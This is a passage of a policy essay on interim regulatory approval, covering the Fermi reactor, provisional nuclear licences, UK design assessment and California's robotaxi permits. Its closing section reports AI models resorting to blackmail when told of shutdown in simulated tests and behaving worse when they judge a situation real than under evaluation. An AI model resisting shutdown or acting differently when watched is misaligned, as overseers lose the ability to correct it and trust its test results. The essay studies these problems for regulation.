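Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe that the AEC could ignore the money a company had invested. He wrote that after a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". Brennan answered that the Court could not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers. By then PRDC had filled the reactor's main cooling system with sodium, according to *Fermi*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC.

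Even an unbiased regulator can reach a different decision once a reactor exists. Suppose a reactor costs 100 to build, will produce electricity worth 120, and has an expected accident cost of 30. Before construction, the project has a net value of 120 − 100 − 30 = −10, so nobody should build it. After construction, the 100 has already been spent, so running the reactor has a net value of 120 − 30 = 90. A regulator that weighed costs against benefits, as EPA does for pesticides, would then license the reactor, even though it should not have allowed construction to begin.

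The law was meant to prevent this by setting a safety standard that the investment could not lower. But "reasonable assurance" is a matter of judgement, and an official who wants a reactor to open may find the same evidence more reassuring. ORISE's *Independent Confirmatory Survey Summary and Results* records that the AEC licensed the Fermi reactor in May 1963. Douglas would have predicted this, but it should also have happened if PRDC had answered the safety questions, so we can't tell from this licence alone which explanation is right.

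The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes another option, available to American companies since 1989, which is a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The company must supply essentially all the information for an operating licence before it builds, and the combined licence lists the tests that the finished plant must pass. Before the company loads fuel, opponents can ask for a hearing only on whether the plant passes those tests. Most of the argument therefore happens before construction, when a refusal costs the company less. However, engineers must understand the design well enough to write the tests in advance, which they could not have done for the Fermi reactor in 1956.

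### The 1966 meltdown

The Fermi reactor's operating licence did not let PRDC run it at full power immediately. The reactor first sustained a nuclear reaction in August 1963, and PRDC tested it at no more than 1 megawatt of heat until December 1965, when it began raising the power after receiving a separate high-power licence. The Supreme Court had cited these gradual steps, each with a public hearing, as one of the safeguards that made the provisional permit acceptable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license* still lets a company request testing at up to 1% of full power while a hearing on its licence continues.

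On 5 October 1966, operators were slowly raising the power when they noticed that parts of the core were unusually hot. The reactor was producing 31 megawatts of heat, about 15% of the 200 megawatts allowed for its first core (Tashimo, 1970). A loose zirconium plate had blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies had begun to melt. Radiation alarms sounded, and the operators shut the reactor down. There was no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant.

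*Meltdown Proof*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, reports that the blockage cut the flow to the two assemblies by about 97%. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted. The article says the reactor was at 50% power, but Tashimo's lower figure comes from a more detailed investigation.

The plate was itself a safety measure. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, notes that PRDC installed it in 1959 as part of a structure meant to limit the damage if the reactor lost its coolant. The accident therefore fits Brooks's warning about trivial details much better than it fits the advisory committee's main fears about how the core would respond to heat or how molten fuel might behave. A full safety review in 1956 could not have examined the plate, because PRDC had not yet added it, so the accident doesn't show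 that the AEC should have demanded one then. The review before the operating licence could have caught the problem but didn't.

The power limit probably helped, because a reactor at 15% of its permitted power produces about 15% of the heat and builds up radioactive material more slowly. A blockage at full power could have melted more fuel and released more radioactivity inside the plant. Unlike a limit on the number of users, the power limit left the people of Detroit living just as close to the reactor but made the worst accident they faced smaller. Each increase in power was also a test, because operators could look for faults at that level before going higher.

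Low-power running cannot reveal faults that appear only at higher temperatures or after years of wear. The accident did not test whether the containment building would have withstood a larger one. It does not establish either that a fast breeder near Detroit was safe or that a major release of radiation was close.

The repairs and investigation took almost four years. Hanauer (1969), writing as chairman of the advisory committee, told the AEC that the reactor could safely resume operation at up to 200 megawatts. PRDC restarted it in 1970 and closed it in 1972.

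### Provisional operating licences

The AEC could also issue a provisional operating licence, which let a company run a new reactor commercially, nominally for 18 months, before the AEC made its final decision. The NRC's *Facilities License Application Record* (1980) gives the dates of the provisional licences and of conversions before 1980.

| Reactor | Provisional licence | Full-term licence | Approximate time between them |
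|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden 1, Illinois | 1959 | 1960 | 1 year |
| Yankee-Rowe, Massachusetts | 1960 | 1961 | 1 year |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | 1962 | 1964 | 20 months |
| Humboldt Bay, California | 1962 | 1969 | 6 years |
| Connecticut Yankee, Connecticut | 1967 | 1974 | 7 years |
| Nine Mile Point 1, New York | 1969 | 1974 | 5 years |
| Monticello, Minnesota | 1970 | 1981 | 10 years |
| Ginna, New York | 1969 | 1984 | 15 years |
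| Palisades, Michigan | 1971 | 1991 | 20 years |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 1969 | 1991 | 22 years |

The first conversions took about as long as the AEC intended, but later ones took far longer. In March 1980, eight reactors were still running on provisional licences. One of them, San Onofre 1 in California, had held its licence for 13 years.

The licences were issued for 18 months, but a company that applied in time for a full-term licence could keep running its reactor until the regulator decided. Neither side had much reason to hurry, because the company was already selling electricity and the regulator had more urgent work. Walker reports that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. A refusal would also have shut down a working power station, so the pressure Douglas described was even stronger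 than for a reactor that had never run.

Provisional status seems to have made little practical difference. At the Dresden site in Illinois, the AEC gave Dresden 2 a provisional licence in December 1969 and Dresden 3 a full one 13 months later. In 1980, the NRC listed the same permitted power for both reactors. By then the regulator had stopped issuing provisional licences for new applications. The Code of Federal Regulations permits them only for cases that the AEC had publicly announced by 30 March 1970.

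Safety rules had meanwhile become stricter, so a reactor that met the standards of 1969 might not meet those of 1980. In 1977 the NRC began the Systematic Evaluation Program, which compared some of the oldest plants with the newer rules on more than a hundred topics, such as earthquakes, floods and fires. Reviewers then considered the differences together and decided which justified changes to the plant. This was more practical than requiring an old reactor to meet every new rule, but it let the NRC accept weaknesses it would not have allowed in a new one.

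Ginna, Palisades and Oyster Creek went through the programme before receiving full-term licences. Yankee-Rowe also went through it, although it had held a full-term licence since 1961. The NRC chose plants largely because of their age, and a full-term licence did not guarantee that a plant met current standards. The NRC would still have needed this review even if it had converted every provisional licence on time. Ginna and Monticello remained licensed to operate in September 2024, according to the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactor Operating Licenses*.

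In 1972, Congress created a separate kind of temporary licence, which the AEC could issue before a plant's public hearing had finished if the region needed the electricity. A federal appeals court had ruled the year before that the AEC was doing too little to assess the environmental effects of reactors, and utilities feared long delays for plants that were almost ready. The AEC still had to find that the plant was safe, whereas a provisional licence postponed the final safety decision. The AEC's power to issue temporary licences expired in October 1973, the end date Congress had set.

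### Interim criteria for emergency cooling

The AEC meanwhile issued 38 construction permits between 1963 and 1969 for reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek, Walker reports, although operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down, and if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core can melt. Experts had trusted the containment building to hold the radioactive material from a small reactor, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might not hold if a large reactor's core melted. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water after a leak.

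Nobody had tested such a system at a realistic scale. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but weak management, a design change and lack of money delayed the project. The AEC also moved some of its safety research funds to breeder reactor development, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. Because the AEC, as the regulator, was responsible for the late evidence, no deadline or penalty for the power companies would have produced it.

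In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in its size, design and water channels, so the tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor. But the researchers had not expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how a large reactor would behave.

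The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling. A company had to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a major leak. At higher temperatures the zirconium in the tubes reacts rapidly with steam, which produces more heat and makes the tubes brittle. If the calculated temperature was too high, the company could lower it by running the reactor at lower power. The interim criteria therefore worked partly as an exposure limit, as the start-up limits had at Fermi.

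This approach was weak because companies used the same sort of calculations to demonstrate compliance that the Idaho tests had called into question. A strict temperature limit gives little protection if the predicted temperature is wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its reservations. Other critics wanted the AEC to shut down the 11 plants then operating. The AEC considered the test results serious but saw no evidence that existing designs were fundamentally flawed, and it thought its cautious engineering assumptions left enough margin.

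The AEC opened a public hearing in early 1972, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule, adopted at the end of 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and specified how companies had to do the calculations. Walker describes the changes from the interim criteria as small but important.

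The interim criteria lasted about two and a half years, much less time than the interim permission for brominated vegetable oil or many of the provisional licences. The hearing let critics question the AEC's evidence and forced the agency to defend it in public. But Walker thinks the AEC damaged its credibility by rushing out the criteria to avoid licensing delays instead of openly admitting how uncertain it was. Critics had long argued that an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power should not regulate it, and in 1974 Congress voted to split the AEC and give its regulatory work to the NRC.

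## Interim design acceptance for reactors in the United Kingdom

British regulators can provisionally approve a reactor design through "generic design assessment" (GDA), which began in 2007 and examines a design separately from any plan to build it at a particular site. The AEC let companies build reactors while important safety questions were still open, but in Britain nobody may start building a reactor's safety-related parts until the designer has answered the open questions.

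### How the assessment works

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses a design's safety and security, and the Environment Agency assesses its environmental effects in England. The designer requests and pays for the assessment. Four designs entered the first round, but two dropped out in 2008, leaving the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse.

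The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (2011) describes the four steps of the first round. The first step was preparatory. In the second, inspectors looked for fundamental flaws and examined the designer's claims, such as that the reactor will shut down even if its main computer fails. In the third, they reviewed the reactor's main systems and the arguments for the claims, for example that a second system using different technology can shut the reactor down. In the fourth, they examined the design in detail and checked the evidence, such as tests of that second system. They checked samples because a full safety case runs to thousands of documents.

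At the last step, ONR could refuse the design, grant a full Design Acceptance Confirmation, or grant an interim one. It granted the interim version if it was "largely content" but some problems remained. The Environment Agency issued a parallel document, the interim Statement of Design Acceptability.

A "GDA issue" was a problem the regulators considered "significant, but resolvable", and that the designer had to resolve before safety-related construction could begin. The designer had to write a resolution plan for each issue, setting out the work, methods, documents it would submit and dates. ONR granted interim acceptance only after judging every plan credible, meaning that the proposed work should be enough to resolve the issue. EPA, by contrast, let Bayer sell clothianidin before seeing even a draft plan for the hive study.

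ONR recorded less urgent matters as "assessment findings". These were important to safety, but the reactor's future operator could deal with them during detailed design, construction or testing.

### The UK EPR and the AP1000

ONR had planned to announce its conclusions on both designs in June 2011. After the Fukushima accident that March, it waited for a report on the lessons for Britain and added an issue about those lessons to each design's list. Both designs received interim acceptance in December 2011.

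| | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open issues at interim acceptance | 31 | 51 |
| Prospective buyer in 2011 | EDF itself, for Hinkley Point in Somerset | None confirmed |
| ONR closed the issues | March to December 2012 | October 2016 to March 2017 |
| Full acceptance | December 2012 | March 2017 |

The number of issues is a poor guide to which design was closer to acceptance. Nuclear Engineering International (2011) reported that Kevin Allars, who ran ONR's work on new reactors, warned against comparing the totals because the issues differed in size.

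EDF and Areva started on their issues straight away. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012), they made 82 changes to the design over the whole assessment. One change added a storey to two buildings to make room for safety equipment. Another removed doors from compartments around the used fuel pool because water could have leaked through them. Such changes are fairly cheap at the design stage but would be very expensive after the concrete had been poured.

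Westinghouse told the regulator in 2011 that it would not begin resolving the GDA issues with its AP1000 design until it had secured funding. Westinghouse paused the assessment and returned in 2014, when a company called NuGen was planning to build three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria, though it never built them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) reports that Westinghouse then submitted about 600 documents and answered about 500 questions.

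The AP1000's issues stayed open for more than five years without putting anyone at risk. The Palisades reactor in Michigan, by comparison, ran on a provisional licence for 20 years. The pause did create difficulties for the regulator, ONR, which reassigned its staff, and for the designer, Westinghouse, which had to account for technical standards that had changed since its original analysis.

### One issue from finding to closure

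The most prominent dispute over the EPR concerned its control and instrumentation, the sensors, computers and switches that run the reactor and shut it down in an emergency. The regulator was then the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear division became ONR in 2011. HSE inspectors called the arrangement "overly complex" in a letter to the companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). The design relied on two computer systems that came from the same original developer and exchanged a lot of information. Less critical systems could also send signals to more critical ones.

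EDF and Areva claimed that the main protection system would fail only once in every 100,000 times the reactor needed it, and the backup once in 10,000. Together, they would fail once in a billion:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

That was a hundred times better than the figure for Sizewell B, an existing British reactor whose backup does not rely on software. The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If 1% of the main system's failures had a cause that also disabled the backup, such as a shared software error, both would fail about once in 10 million times (10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷), a hundred times more often than claimed. HSE thought even the separate figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

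HSE suggested a backup without computers, like the one planned for the EPR in Finland. The French and Finnish regulators had similar concerns, and the three agencies published them together in November 2009 in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*. EDF and Areva agreed to add such a backup, and HSE closed its original complaint in November 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*.

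The companies had not yet supplied details of the new backup's design, so the backup became one of six GDA issues about control systems. In *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked them to explain which standards the backup would meet, which safety functions it would perform and why, and how they would test and maintain it. They sent 24 documents and improved them after ONR commented. By the end of the assessment, they had also lowered their reliability claims for the computer systems, stopped other systems from sending network messages to the main protection system, and added displays and manual controls built to the highest safety class.

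Another of the six issues concerned the software in the main protection system. EDF and Areva agreed to a programme of about 50,000 tests. If these were all realistic, independent trials and the system passed every one, they would give more than 99% confidence that it fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Supporting the original claim of once in 100,000 with even 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Some of the 50,000 tests are other kinds of software check, so the actual programme would support less than this calculation suggests. The calculation still shows why lowering the claim made it easier to support with evidence.

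The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) closed the issue about the backup before it was built. The companies had described the backup and explained why it should work, but they could not complete its safety case until the first one had been tested in a factory. The inspector acknowledged in ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) that a lack of detailed design had limited parts of the assessment, and left the missing information for the operator to provide later. Closing the issue therefore meant that ONR expected the backup to be safe and knew what evidence it still needed.

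### What interim acceptance gave the designer

Unlike most conditional approvals, interim acceptance did not permit anyone to use the technology. While issues remained open, the public got no electricity from the reactor and faced no danger from it. Both the yearly benefit and the yearly harm would therefore be zero in the formula used earlier to compare early approval with waiting.

The designer gained a public statement of how much work remained. ONR published each issue with the action required and the designer's plan for resolving it. When dates slipped, ONR published the new schedule beside the original, so potential buyers and critics could see the delay. EPA, by comparison, could not reliably say which pesticide studies were missing. ONR also said it would not reassess settled parts of the design when a company applied to build at a particular site, unless something relevant had changed.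 This commitment was valuable to investors, although interim acceptance had no legal force.

Westinghouse could not build a reactor until it finished the work, so ONR did not need to set a deadline or threaten a fine. FDA, by contrast, has to act to remove a drug whose confirmatory trial is late, and patients may object. But ONR's approach works only if the evidence can be produced without using the technology. Engineers can analyse pipes and software before a reactor is built, whereas a confirmatory drug trial has to give the drug to patients.

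### Pressure from contracts and schedules

Nuclear Engineering International reported that by July 2011 EDF and Areva were already discussing with the regulator which issues to settle first so that they could proceed with contracts and early site work at Hinkley Point. NNB GenCo, the company that planned to run the plant, worked with them on the issues in 2012 and wanted "positive and early outcomes" that suited its design work and contracts. ONR granted it a site licence on 26 November 2012, when at least one issue was still open. Like interim acceptance, the licence did not allow construction of the power station, which needed separate permission.

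That year ONR also began closing issues before it published its technical reports on them, because the reports were taking months to complete. It closed an issue once a review panel had agreed that the companies' response was adequate. The panel added a check, but the public learned of each closure before it could read the full reasons. ONR handled the AP1000 better, formally closing each issue only after approving the final report on it and publishing all 42 reports alongside its summary of the decision.

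The design changes suggest that ONR resisted the pressure, though its closing of all 82 issues doesn't show this by itself. Refusal would also have been less costly than at the Fermi reactor, where PRDC had already built the plant by the time it needed an operating licence. EDF and Areva paid about £32 million for ONR's whole assessment of the EPR, on top of their own engineering costs, but this was small compared with the cost of a nuclear power station.

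The published list also depended on whether ONR classified a problem as a GDA issue, which held up construction, or an assessment finding, which did not. ONR recorded 708 assessment findings for the AP1000, including 112 while it was closing the 51 issues. Many of these needed information about the site or the finished equipment, so it was reasonable to leave them until later. But a regulator in a hurry could shorten its list of issues by classifying more problems as findings, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

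ONR also became less strict about when operators had to resolve findings. For the EPR, it had set 17 construction milestones by which the operator had to resolve particular findings. These did not match the operator's own schedule, which had four main stages. For the AP1000, the operator would propose the dates and discuss them with ONR.

### The process in 2025 and 2026

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) still provides for interim acceptance, but ONR now expects to need a separate period for resolving GDA issues only "by exception". The assessment has three steps. The first, which ONR expects to take a year, settles the assessment's scope and identifies obvious gaps. The second looks for fundamental problems over another year, and the third examines the design in detail over two years. Both full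 and interim acceptance last ten years, so the AP1000's full acceptance is due to lapse in March 2027 unless Westinghouse renews it.

A designer can now stop after the second step and receive a "GDA statement", in which ONR gives its view of whether the design could be acceptable and lists the gaps. GE Vernova Hitachi completed a two-step assessment in December 2025. In March 2026, a Rolls-Royce design was in the third step and a Holtec design was in the second, according to a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reported that in September the government told the regulators to start assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100.

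The government also wants approvals to be faster. In November 2025, a government taskforce called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the regulators set a target of two years for assessing a design, excluding the first step, compared with three years for the second and third steps under the 2024 guidance. Designers will have to meet stricter entry criteria, because assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and all the documents are ready at the start.

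The regulators plan to replace the current guidance by spring 2027 and to issue a single joint decision on each design. They don't mention interim acceptance in the plan, so they may drop it. Stricter entry criteria should reduce the need for interim acceptance by leaving fewer issues open at the end of an assessment. But if a two-year assessment runs out of time, the regulators will have to extend it, accept the design provisionally or leave more work for the operator.

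Generic design assessment (GDA) is voluntary, and some developers now apply for a site licence without it. Their designs don't get the early public list of GDA issues, but the developers still need ONR's permission before starting safety-related construction.

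## Permits that limit exposure: automated vehicles

No one can measure how often an automated vehicle injures other people until it shares the road with them, whereas British inspectors could examine a reactor's pipes and software before it was built. California lets companies put such vehicles on the road in stages, restricts where and when they drive, and can tighten those restrictions within days.

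### Why test driving cannot prove that deaths are rare

Suppose a fleet has a fixed chance *r* of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. If no deaths occur, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate high enough to make that chance less than 5%. The highest rate still possible is about

r = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same rule gave the 300,000 failure-free trials needed to support the original claim about the EPR's main protection system.

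In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this rate to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing their rates would take fewer miles.

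| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance. After a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

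The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but companies keep changing their software. An update can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed, so strictly the count starts again each time. A company may have good reasons to think most of its old evidence still applies, but it has to argue for this separately. The roads, weather and traffic in testing must also resemble those for which the company claims safety. Finally, Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

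A larger fleet collects miles faster. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But they would expose the public to the same number of miles and leave the regulator less time to react. Suppose the cars are ten times as deadly as human drivers, and the regulator needs three weeks to stop them after the first death. A fleet of 100 would cause an expected 0.14 further deaths in those weeks, and a fleet of 10,000 would cause about 14. A limit on fleet size is therefore most valuable when the regulator is slow to withdraw the cars.

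### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company first tests its vehicles with a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. After 50,000 miles it can apply to test without a driver, and after another 50,000 it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. According to a California Assembly briefing, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have a permit to test without one.

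By the rule above, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a vehicle crashes less than about 30 times as often as human drivers. The mileage requirement can screen out crude systems but provides little evidence about good ones, so the DMV has to rely more on the company's safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to show that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The company submits a description of the case and its evidence, and the DMV may consult outside experts.

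The company must also specify the conditions in which its vehicles can operate, including areas, types of road and weather, and certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the permitted area. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it needs approval to add an area or road type, to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or to remove a restriction such as one on driving in fog. For each application, it must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that need approval does not include enlarging the fleet, which affects how many people are exposed, or changing the software, which means the old evidence may no longer apply.

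A company with a deployment permit must report quarterly on its mileage and any vehicles that got stuck. It must also give the DMV the crash reports it files under a 2021 federal order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and must keep reporting crashes to the DMV if NHTSA rescinds the order. The number of crashes means little without the number of miles driven. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law.

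A deployment permit has no expiry date, so the DMV has to act to end it. The DMV can also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, ban it from some types of road, or require a person in the vehicle again. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation can finish, the restriction takes effect immediately. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale for two and a half years while its manufacturer contested the withdrawal.

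Companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides in robotaxis, or driverless taxis. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operate in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the CPUC, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. The CPUC approved the plan in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

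### The Cruise suspension

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco. That August, after one of them collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

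Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but that a poor internet connection had hampered them, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

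On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that had left out the dragging, and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

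The DMV acted far faster than FDA, which took 33 months to withdraw Pepaxto's approval after the failed result. The DMV's decision was also easier, because robotaxi passengers could take ordinary taxis, whereas some Pepaxto patients had run out of approved treatments. But the DMV did not have the full video for the first 11 days, during which Cruise's cars kept driving.

The stronger reason for the suspension was that the DMV could no longer trust Cruise's reports. If a company's account of one crash can't be trusted, the regulator has reason to doubt its other crash reports and its safety case. The crash itself was a weaker reason, because one crash is little evidence of a fleet's crash rate and a human driver caused the first impact.

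The 2026 rules reduce the DMV's dependence on companies for data. The DMV can demand video and sensor data after a crash, investigate incidents that the public posts online, and suspend a permit over misleading information. Most of the data still comes from the company's own vehicles. The rules require each vehicle to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the most important part of the Cruise crash came after the first impact.

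### Comparing driverless and human crash rates

Researchers have also used crash reports filed under NHTSA's order to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two such studies, both by Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than human drivers. The second, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles, enough to analyse 11 types of crash separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

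The human benchmark is the most difficult part of these comparisons. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't report theirs. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Researchers have to correct for this, but too large a correction would make human drivers look worse than they are. The human data also has to come from similar roads and vehicles.

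Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for human drivers of new cars with modern safety features. Waymo helped produce this study too, so neither comparison is fully independent. But moderate errors in the benchmark would not reverse differences this large.

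The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's driverless mileage reached 170.7 million at the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, still short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles without a death. If Waymo kept up that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles by the summer, but with software that had changed many times over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. In 2015 Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 vehicles. Limited commercial use produced evidence on injuries that a test fleet would have taken decades to collect, and the DMV could consult the early results before it let Waymo expand. This approach worked because minor crashes happen often enough to count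 and rarely do much harm.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Evidence gathered under one set of limits may not apply when the regulator relaxes them. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so the crash studies provide very little evidence about how its cars behave on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

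The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, and announced the ban on 17 November. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone and that no car had collided with anything. It also restricted its freeway service in other states while it reviewed its performance.

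Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, so cars that share a program are not independent tests of it. But an update that works can correct the fault in all of them, whereas careless human drivers each have to learn separately.

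Unlike with Cruise, the DMV did not wait for an injury before acting. It could also address the specific problem without stopping Waymo's service on city streets, where the evidence of safety is strongest. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the freeway ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The ban applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore appears to be free to test on freeways with a person in the driver's seat and collect the evidence it needs to get the ban lifted.

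## Whether frontier AI fits the conditions

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for every customer at once, much as Waymo can update its whole fleet. Such a model could therefore meet one condition for early approval, quick withdrawal, more easily than almost any drug or pesticide. It is harder to ensure that the missing evidence arrives while the model is still in use and that harm stays limited until then.

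### Test results as surrogate endpoints

A regulator deciding whether to provisionally approve a frontier model would rely mostly on test results. It would check whether the model can plan a pathogen release, break into a practice network or misbehave in a staged situation, because it can't wait for a real attack. These results are surrogate endpoints, like tumour shrinkage in cancer trials, and are useful only if they predict real harm. Drug researchers can check a surrogate against patient outcomes across many trials, but nobody can check AI tests against catastrophes in this way because no AI model has caused one.

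A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic placed its Claude Opus 4 model in a simulated company where emails suggested that it would be shut down. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model used blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. Other companies' models behaved similarly, and models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real.

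If that pattern is general, tests make models look safer than they are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it misbehaves in 1% of all tests. If its successor recognises 98%, the rate falls to 0.1%. The successor looks ten times safer but behaves no better in real use. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An automated summary by PulseAugur lists this problem among METR's concerns.

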